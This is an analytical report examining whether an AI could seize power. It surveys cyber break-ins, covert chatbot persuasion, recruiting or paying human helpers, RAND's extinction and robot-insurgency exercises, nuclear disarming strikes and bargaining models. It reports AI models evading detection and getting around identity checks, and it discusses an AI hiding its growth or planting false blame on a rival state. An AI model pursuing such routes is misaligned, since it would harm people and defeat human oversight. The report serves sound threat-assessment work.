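The break-ins are weak evidence that AI would seek power. The models worked alone, stuck to their assigned task, made no attempt to hide, and ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released products. The break-ins are better evidence about how hard AI intruders are to detect. If intruders that weren't hiding went unnoticed for three to seven months, one that was hiding might last longer. The July cases involved only basic techniques, so better routine security might have stopped them.

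### Finding flaws and fixing them

An attacker breaking into well-defended software has to find a flaw and then work out how to exploit it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about 15 tests, most of which measure exploitation. On this combined measure, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April so they could secure their software, was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: three to 13 months).

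Its advantage in finding flaws is less clear. In May, 21 large organisations recorded 262% more serious flaws than their 2025 average, but Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million of computing for the search. In curl, which is widely used and heavily checked software, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's maintainers had already used other AI tools, which may have found most of the flaws.

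When someone finds a software flaw, the software's maker responds with a fix, and attackers then look for a new flaw or for users who haven't installed the fix. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 newly published flaws in 2026 by 13 November, more than twice the total for 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to the use of AI to search for flaws.

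Attackers use only a small share of these flaws. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* puts the share at 1.4% for the first half of the year, down from 1.9% a year earlier, and it was still about 1.4% in November. Attackers were no more likely to use flaws that AI had found than other flaws. But the total number of flaws is rising, so a steady share means more exploited flaws. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports a narrower count by Google's researchers, who found 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026 and 127 in all of 2025, an increase of about two-thirds per month.

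Attackers have also become faster. According to KIberblick, the median time between the publication of a flaw and its first known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. An organisation that takes 100 days to install a fix used to be protected before the typical first attack, but no longer is.

Repair of software flaws has not kept up with discovery. The Next Web reports that at one point during Anthropic's programme, people had confirmed 1,726 of the flaws that Mythos Preview found in open-source software and patched 97, or about 6%. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000*, whose forecast turned out far too low, attributes the delay to a shortage of people to check flaws and write fixes. Large companies have coped better. Anthropic reports that one release from the security firm Palo Alto Networks contained more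 than five times as many patches as usual. Defenders have also changed their procedures. The curl project now discusses minor flaws in public so that more people can help, and American federal agencies must fix the most dangerous flaws within three days.

### Attack now, defence later

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collects nine arguments that cyber conflict favours attackers and nine that it favours defenders. Attackers need only one success and can choose whom to strike and when. Defenders design the networks, can monitor them, and may have several layers of protection. Lohn finds that AI will strengthen some of these advantages and weaken others, with no single answer about which side gains overall.

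Many people who expect defence to win in the long run argue that a program has a limited number of flaws, and that its maker can search for them before anyone else sees the code. Things might still get worse first. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and the attacker and the defender search for them independently with equally good AI tools. The attacker can use any flaw it finds that the defender hasn't fixed.

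| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Usable flaws if the defender fixes all it finds | Usable flaws if the defender fixes half |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | About 10 |
| 50% | 25 | About 38 |
| 99% | 1 | 50 |

If the defender fixes every flaw it finds, better search tools help the attacker until each side finds half the flaws, and then help the defender. If the defender fixes only half of what it finds, better tools keep helping the attacker. The long-run case for defence therefore depends on faster repair as well as better searching, and on how much new code people write, since new code brings new flaws.

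The model leaves out differences between defenders. Lohn notes that small organisations can't afford large security teams, and that systems such as water and transport are too numerous and varied to defend equally well. Water and transport are also among the systems that would give an AI physical power. Keeping the best tools away from attackers gives defenders time, but perhaps not much. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Uren takes it to mean that the agencies believe powerful hacking abilities can no longer be restricted to well-meaning users.

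### Out-persuading the experts

An AI that can't do something through a computer might persuade a person to do it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several kinds of human persuader. Participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text, and rated it again. The table shows how far each kind of persuader moved the ratings, compared with a chat about something unrelated.

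| Persuader | Average shift in points |
|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI writing at human speed and length | About 10 |
| AI without limits | About 14 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, prepared for weeks and could win £1,000. Their coaching included practice against the AI that had beaten them. The AI's lead disappeared when Hackenburg and colleagues made it write as slowly and briefly as the debaters did. Without those limits, it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 when limited. Participants were poor at telling true claims from false ones. Because the advantage comes from the volume of text, it might shrink in a telephone call, where the AI can't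 speak much faster than a person can listen.

The AI also raised more money than professional fundraisers when participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, talking to the AI increased the average donation by about 21 pence, and talking to a professional fundraiser increased it by about 7 pence. At least where little is at stake, this is evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that trained people are already close to the limit of persuasion. It doesn't test their narrower prediction about acts that seriously harm the person who does them.

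When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. After about four and a half months, the AI had no detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

People in these experiments had agreed to discuss politics, which most chatbot users rarely do. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot for everyday use. For some of them, the chatbot quietly argued against their views on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted the conversation.

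Eight weeks with the covert chatbot moved support for a specific proposal by about one percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero, though a more sensitive measure detected a small effect. A single openly persuasive conversation moved support by 21 points. Four in ten people with the covert chatbot never encountered its argument, even after Velez and colleagues added features to encourage talk about economics. Those who did encounter it moved only about a fifth as far as people who had the open conversation, perhaps because the chatbot mentioned the subject only briefly.

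People also rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it. More frequent or forceful arguments might have worked better, but they would have been easier to notice. Velez and colleagues changed only the chatbot's instructions, so a company that trained a model to persuade might achieve more.

### Warnings and recruits

Telling people that they are talking to an AI does little to make it less persuasive, because they usually know already. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a persuasive chatbot. It moved opinions by 12.6 points with no label and 13.1 points with a prominent AI label. When participants also saw that the chatbot had been instructed to persuade them and to hide that it was doing so, the shift fell to 6.3 points.

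A hostile AI wouldn't disclose its instructions, but a general warning may protect people nearly as well as disclosure would. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told some participants that chatbots can have motives to persuade and may present information selectively. This cut the persuasive effect by about 48%. Saying which side the chatbot would argue for made no significant difference. Defenders could therefore issue such a warning before they knew an AI's goals.

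Without help, people often miss persuasion. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) tested chatbots that steered shoppers towards sponsored products. In that study, 35% of participants detected the steering when they saw a warning and clear labels, but fewer than 10% did when the chatbot had instructions to hide its intent. Warnings may also lose their effect as people get used to them.

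Recruiting helpers differs from changing average opinion because an AI might need only a few people out of millions. Suppose it asks 100,000 people to do something risky, one in 1,000 agrees, and one in 100 of the others reports it. It gains 100 helpers and prompts about 1,000 reports. If a public warning halves the number who agree and doubles the number who report, it gets 50 helpers and about 2,000 reports. An AI could reduce reports by choosing targets carefully or making the request look harmless. But a helper who has to keep a secret for months has time to reconsider, and the experiments suggest that most of a single conversation's effect wears off.

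### Hired hands and borrowed machines

Paying people avoids some of these problems, since a courier or an electrician will do an ordinary job for a customer they never meet. The AI would first need money, and it could earn some by freelancing. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. In October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for two other leading models.

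A freelancer whose work fell short on three projects out of five would struggle to keep clients, but an AI with that record could still make money by attempting many projects at once. If each attempt cost $20 and acceptable work paid $200, an AI with a 41.3% success rate would earn an average of about $63 per attempt after costs. At the 2.5% success rate of 13 months earlier, it would have lost $15 per attempt. The improvement also means that an AI needs fewer human helpers for work it can do on a computer.

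Earning and spending money requires accounts, and identity checks can stop an AI from opening them. During the most serious of the 2026 break-ins, Claude Mythos 5 tried several ways to get money for a phone number to register an account, but all of them failed. It then got around the checks by finding a free service that didn't require a phone number.

Robots would spare an AI from needing to find willing workers, but they are still unreliable. The best language model in Artificial Analysis' humanoid tests had a 61% success rate. At that rate, it would complete five such tasks in a row about 8% of the time. Based on Playground's figures for real robots, model use costs about $230 an hour, more than most manual workers cost. These results are improving quickly.

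An AI can also operate machines that aren't humanoid. Anthropic has begun offering research laboratories and manufacturers an early version of a shared standard that lets AI agents control physical devices. Someone who gives an AI control of a laboratory machine can usually switch the machine off at the wall. Switching machines off gets harder as more of them depend on the same AI, or if nobody is in the building.

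### Speed and trust

Of the three routes, computers give an AI the best chance of spreading before anyone responds, because copying a program takes seconds and the break-ins of 2026 went unnoticed for months. But computers mostly provide information, money and access, which defenders can take away once they notice the intrusion. Robots are the slowest route, because somebody has to build, deliver and repair each one, and the world still makes few that could replace a worker.

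People fall between these extremes. An AI can talk to millions of them at once and may get small favours before any warning goes out. Hiring them takes longer, because banks, clients and suppliers have to keep accepting the AI as a customer or contractor. An AI could use the fast routes to fund the slow ones, for example by spending stolen money on labour, but each payment would create records investigators could follow. An AI that people had already put in charge of a company would have much less to hide.

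Some kinds of help are also harder for an AI to get than others. A driver can make a delivery in an afternoon without knowing what is in the box, but running a power grid takes thousands of people who keep coming to work for years, even if they learn they are working for an AI. The persuasion experiments provide no evidence that a conversation can secure that kind of loyalty, so an AI would have to keep paying these workers, threaten them, or keep them from finding out.

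## Attacks that leave no time to respond

An AI's helpers would have a much easier job if its attack succeeded within hours, because they would have to keep it secret only until then. Most of the evidence that defenders adapt also wouldn't apply to such an attack, because it would be over before they had time to respond.

### Secrecy, speed and permanence

An attack that leaves no time to respond has to meet three conditions. Its preparation must stay secret, or the defenders will start responding before the attack begins. The attack must finish before they can organise a response. Its effects must also last, because defenders who can rebuild will have adapted by the next attack.

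Ukraine met the first two conditions in June 2025. Kritik Bakış's *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) describes how Ukrainian security services hid short-range attack drones in cargo trucks near Russian air bases, some as far away as the Chinese border. Most of the bases housed bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. But Russia still had its missiles and submarines, and the war continued.

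A more complete attack is often harder to keep secret, because it needs more preparation, which creates more chances of discovery. Suppose that preparing each site carries a 1% chance of discovery, and that one discovery exposes the whole plan. The attacker has about a 90% chance of secretly preparing 10 sites, 37% for 100 and less than 1% for 500. If an AI cut the risk to 0.1% per site, it would still have about a 39% chance of being caught before it had prepared 500.

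A fast attack is also hard to make permanent. A cyberattack can finish in minutes, but staff can often restore computers from backups. A military occupation can last longer but takes an army. An attacker could try to destroy so much infrastructure that people couldn't rebuild it, but an AI without its own repair crews would lose its electricity too.

An attack can sometimes rely on secrecy instead of speed. If nobody noticed a process until its effects were irreversible, it would be too late to respond, even if the process had taken years.

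### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published by three RAND researchers in May 2025, looks for attacks that would meet these conditions on the scale of human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, explains the method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try, and they didn't count the collapse of civilisation as success.

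The table combines Vermeer's account with findings from the report, as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

| Threat | Main obstacle to extinction | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | The world's 12,000 or so warheads couldn't hit everyone or contaminate all usable farmland | No plausible way to cause extinction |
| Pathogens | Isolated communities would cut themselves off | Impossible to rule out |
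| Gases that heat the planet | Someone would have to make a few hundred million tons without being stopped | A true extinction threat, but with an unclear role for AI |

Killing almost everyone isn't enough to cause extinction. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. *Extinction of the human species* argues that a catastrophe would have to eliminate virtually everyone in all the environments where people live, and that people's ability to learn about the threat and respond would have to fail.

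The heating gases are the clearest example of an attack that relies on secrecy instead of speed, since some persist in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. The amount needed is less than the mass of plastic that people make each year, but making it would still require a very large chemical industry. An AI would have to hide the industry's purpose, and perhaps its effects, from the people who monitor the atmosphere.

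The RAND team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction:

- the objective of causing it
- control over the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep running without people.

An AI that lacked any of these four capabilities would fail. Vermeer calls each scenario immensely challenging to carry out. But he also writes that it isn't absurd to say AI could kill everyone, and that developers might create a system with all four capabilities without meaning to. According to the report, combining methods could make extinction easier, and a small surviving population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

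The study examined three familiar threats, so it can't rule out an unfamiliar one, which is the kind Yudkowsky and Soares would expect a superintelligence to look for. Its conclusion about nuclear war is more reliable because the number of warheads and the distribution of people limit any attacker, however clever.

### Control first, killing later

Critics of the RAND study object that conquerors seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. When German bombers attacked Rotterdam in 1940, they killed about 1,150 of the Netherlands' nine million people, and the country surrendered. An AI that had gained control in a similar way could then take as long as it liked to do anything else, including killing people.

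This objection seems right about takeover, which requires much less killing than extinction, so the RAND study provides little evidence about whether an AI could take over. But the Dutch example also shows that control requires more than frightening a government into surrender. Germany already had an army in the country and could credibly threaten to bomb more cities, and the Dutch could expect most people to survive if they gave up. An AI would still need some way to enforce its orders after the surrender, and people who expected it to kill them later would have little reason to obey.

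The fourth RAND requirement applies less strictly to takeover, because an AI that keeps people alive can make them run its power stations if it can stop them from refusing.

### Beginners in the laboratory

Pathogens are the most worrying of the three threats for a surprise attack because they can spread without further help from the attacker. But the RAND report found that an AI would need people or capable robots to do the physical work, and would then have to keep itself running as people died.

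*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models of mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks. This is some evidence that written advice doesn't quickly replace practical skill. It is weaker evidence about newer models, and the trial didn't test what an AI could do by hiring experienced staff who didn't know the purpose of their work.

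Defenders can also shorten the time it takes to notice an outbreak. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a RAND crisis exercise about AI and viruses. Proposals from the exercise included better biological surveillance and early-warning systems. These would also help against a natural epidemic, so governments can justify them without agreeing about AI.

### What it would take to remove a nuclear deterrent

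A state with a secure "second strike", the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack, can punish an attacker even after losing. To gain a decisive strategic advantage over such a state, an attacker has to remove almost all of its nuclear weapons at once or stop it from using them.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, suggest several ways AI might let a state attack a nuclear-armed rival without facing retaliation. New sensors could make the ocean "transparent" and reveal submarines, software could locate every mobile launcher, and missile defences could stop any missiles that survived the first strike. They call this a "strategic monopoly", as distinct from "subnuclear dominance", in which a state could subdue its rivals in most ways but would still have to fear their nuclear weapons.

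Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage only if it undermined nuclear deterrents and brought a sudden leap in military capability. If the improvement were gradual, rivals could build their own systems or attack the project before it finished. They doubt that a state could keep such a project secret, because rivals could watch its energy use, construction, supply chains and researchers. Rivals might keep up by stealing the technology, or attack out of fear if their spies couldn't get in.

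*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for when a nuclear first strike pays. Suppose the strike costs *I* to carry out and has a probability π of destroying the enemy's weapons. Success brings a prize worth *V*, and failure brings retaliation that costs *D*. The attacker breaks even when

π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I* = 0

which means that the prize must be worth at least

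*V* = (*I* + (1 − π)*D*) ÷ π

Suppose an attacker loses 1 unit by striking and another 1,000 if the strike fails and the victim retaliates. To justify the strike, the prize must be worth about 1,002 units when the chance of success is 50%, 112 when it is 90%, and 11 when it is 99%. Small doubts about success therefore deter an attacker when retaliation would be terrible. These doubts also add up across targets. An attacker with a 99% chance of destroying each of 12 submarines has only about an 89% chance of destroying them all, if the chances are independent.

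### Submarines, trucks and chicken wire

Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace argue that nuclear deterrence will probably survive AI. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, they examine each part of a disarming strike.

Submarines are the hardest targets. They move quietly through tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and seawater blocks radar. They are so hard to detect that they sometimes collide with one another. Each can carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing one submarine could be disastrous. AI could combine faint signals from thousands of sensors, but the defender could jam the sensors or play recorded submarine sounds underwater. *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (Sanchez) compares quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI, and finds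 that only AI processing of sonar brings a real improvement, and an incremental one. *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) adds that the technologies for finding submarines can also help protect them.

Russia and China also carry missiles on trucks. AI is well suited to searching satellite images for these trucks, and could greatly reduce the area an attacker would have to bomb. But the crews can respond by hanging netting over the roads, using decoys and driving faster, none of which requires an AI as good as the attacker's.

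Missile defence has about half an hour to track and destroy warheads that move at 20 times the speed of sound alongside cheap decoys. Disabling the enemy's command network might not prevent retaliation either. Some bunkers are 700 metres underground, and British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may tell them what to do if the country has been destroyed. Winter-Levy considers hacking the most uncertain part, but notes that an attacker can't test its software on the real network without appearing to start a war.

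History partly supports both sides. From the 1960s to the 1980s the US Navy was often good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the Atlantic. The Soviet Union was slow to adapt, but the Americans never came close to being able to destroy all its weapons at once.

### If AI makes the attack cheap

Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that disarming strikes have been too expensive rather than physically impossible. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the country building interceptors loses the spending race. If AI cut the interceptor's cost to $100,000 while the rival's missiles stayed at $1 million, the advantage would reverse. Pimpale thinks AI could cut the cost of military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s, even without better robots. The leading country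 could then afford large constellations of radar satellites, underwater drones to follow submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in space.

Pimpale's own figures make a tenfold cut in costs look difficult. At two launch companies, research and development account for 28% to 48% of spending, and office functions such as finance and law for another 21% or 22%. If AI made all of this free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. For a tenfold cut, the cost of producing and launching the rockets would also have to fall by about 68% to 80%. Pimpale points out that production includes engineering work, and that much of the price of components comes from design and testing. Savings there could close part of the gap, but the companies would still have to pay for metal and welding.

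A slower country might not be able to expand its forces in time. According to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), the United States began building its first Columbia-class submarine in 2020 and expects to finish it in 2031. Even modest changes to warheads typically take a decade. Netting and decoys would be much faster to deploy, so the defender's best hope might be to use simple measures like these while it builds new weapons. The attacker would also have to launch its satellites and interceptors in plain view.

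Those visible preparations are dangerous in themselves. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that merely believing a rival can find your nuclear forces could undermine deterrence. A frightened government might put its missiles on higher alert or attack first. AI could therefore contribute to a nuclear war even if no AI or government could win it.

Most of this debate concerns states. An AI with no country might not fear retaliation as they do, particularly if it had copies in many places and didn't care about the people around them. But it would still need electricity and chips, and a nuclear war would destroy much of the industry that provides them. It also wouldn't control submarines and missile crews until it persuaded, deceived or disabled them. Nuclear weapons are therefore a serious obstacle to an AI that wants to rule the world quickly, although using them against an AI in thousands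 of data centres could be as disastrous for people as for the AI.

### Finding out who attacked

Defenders who survive the first attack have to work out who is responsible. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four RAND exercises about a "robot insurgency". In each two-hour session, 11 to 14 people, including analysts and current and former officials, played the senior officials who advise the US president on national security.

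The exercise had two stages. In the first, a cyberattack hit vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, and killed 26 people in Los Angeles. The participants didn't know who was behind it. In the second stage, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, spread around the world and begun taking over factories.

The participants wanted completely different responses depending on whom they blamed.

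| Suspected attacker | Preferred response |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and prepare for Chinese action elsewhere, such as around Taiwan |
| Terrorists | Build an international coalition, ideally including China |
| A rogue AI | Cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks |

It would be very hard to prepare for war with China while cooperating closely with it. An AI could exploit this by planting evidence against a rival state. If this worked, the two countries best able to stop the AI might spend the first week preparing to fight each other. Participants in all four exercises wanted a private channel to China for such a crisis.

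They also looked for actions that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised. Like the German order to keep U-boats underwater, these actions don't require a correct diagnosis. But participants thought the government would struggle to shut down robots and other connected machines. They didn't know which machines were most at risk, private companies owned many of them, and some thought off-switches would have to be physical because an attacker could disable software ones. In one exercise, participants pointed out that the AI might have compromised the telephones and networks they needed to coordinate a response.

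Many participants thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively once the AI had spread so far. This is a useful warning about preparation, but it isn't evidence that an AI could spread that far, because that was a premise of the scenario. Smith and colleagues also didn't measure how long officials would take to decide. In the scenario, the attacker was identified after one week, whereas the real break-ins of 2026 went unnoticed for months. If an attack took three days and identifying the attacker took seven, only measures that don't depend on knowing who was responsible would help.

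### When the two sides would fight at all

An AI and humanity might avoid war even if their goals conflicted. Most disputes end without war because fighting destroys things that both sides want. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, applies a standard model of bargaining between states to conflict between AI and humanity.

In the model, an AI and humanity are dividing resources worth 1. If they fight, the war destroys a share *d* and the winner takes the rest. The AI wins with probability *p*, so it expects *p*(1 − *d*) from fighting and humanity expects (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). These add up to 1 − *d*, so a peaceful deal has an extra *d* to share. If each side has a 50% chance of winning and war destroys a fifth of the resources, each expects 0.4. Both would therefore prefer any deal that gives the AI between 0.4 and 0.6 to war.

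Goldstein sees three main reasons why bargaining might fail. First, the two sides might disagree about who would win. If the AI thinks it has an 80% chance and people think they have a 70% chance, the AI expects 0.64 from war and people expect 0.56. No deal can give both sides what they expect, because their expectations add up to 1.2 and there is only 1 to divide. Such disagreements are likely because AI capabilities are hard to measure and there has been no war between people and AI to learn from.

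Second, the balance of power might change. Suppose humanity has a 90% chance of winning a war this year but only 10% next year, and whoever wins now also controls next year's resources. If each year's resources are worth 1 and war destroys a fifth of them in both years, humanity can expect 0.72 a year from fighting now, or 1.44 in total. If humanity waits, the AI will accept no less than 0.72 next year, so humanity can get at most 1.28 over the two years, even if the AI gives it everything this year. Humanity would therefore do better to fight now, although both sides agree about the odds and would be better off if the AI could make a binding promise. An AI that expected this would have a reason to hide its growth or attack first.

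Third, the two sides might struggle to limit a war once it started. Human enemies can agree to spare one another's cities or civilians, but an AI may have neither. Its data centres may also be in human cities, so people might be unable to attack them without killing civilians.

Goldstein suggests measuring AI capabilities better, limiting how fast they grow, and giving AI systems property rights, citizenship or even a territory such as Antarctica. Some of these proposals could conflict with keeping AI under control. Property, for example, would give an AI more to lose from a war but would also help it pay for one.

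Goldstein deliberately leaves out AI systems that are dramatically stronger than people, because a side that much stronger has little reason to bargain. Under the formula, if the AI is certain to win, the most it would give people to avoid a war is *d*, the share that the war would destroy. If the AI would also lose almost nothing in a surprise attack, people have almost nothing to bargain with. Anything that makes the AI's victory uncertain or more damaging to it improves people's position, even if they would probably still lose. Examples are a submarine the AI can't find and a power station that its staff can run by hand.
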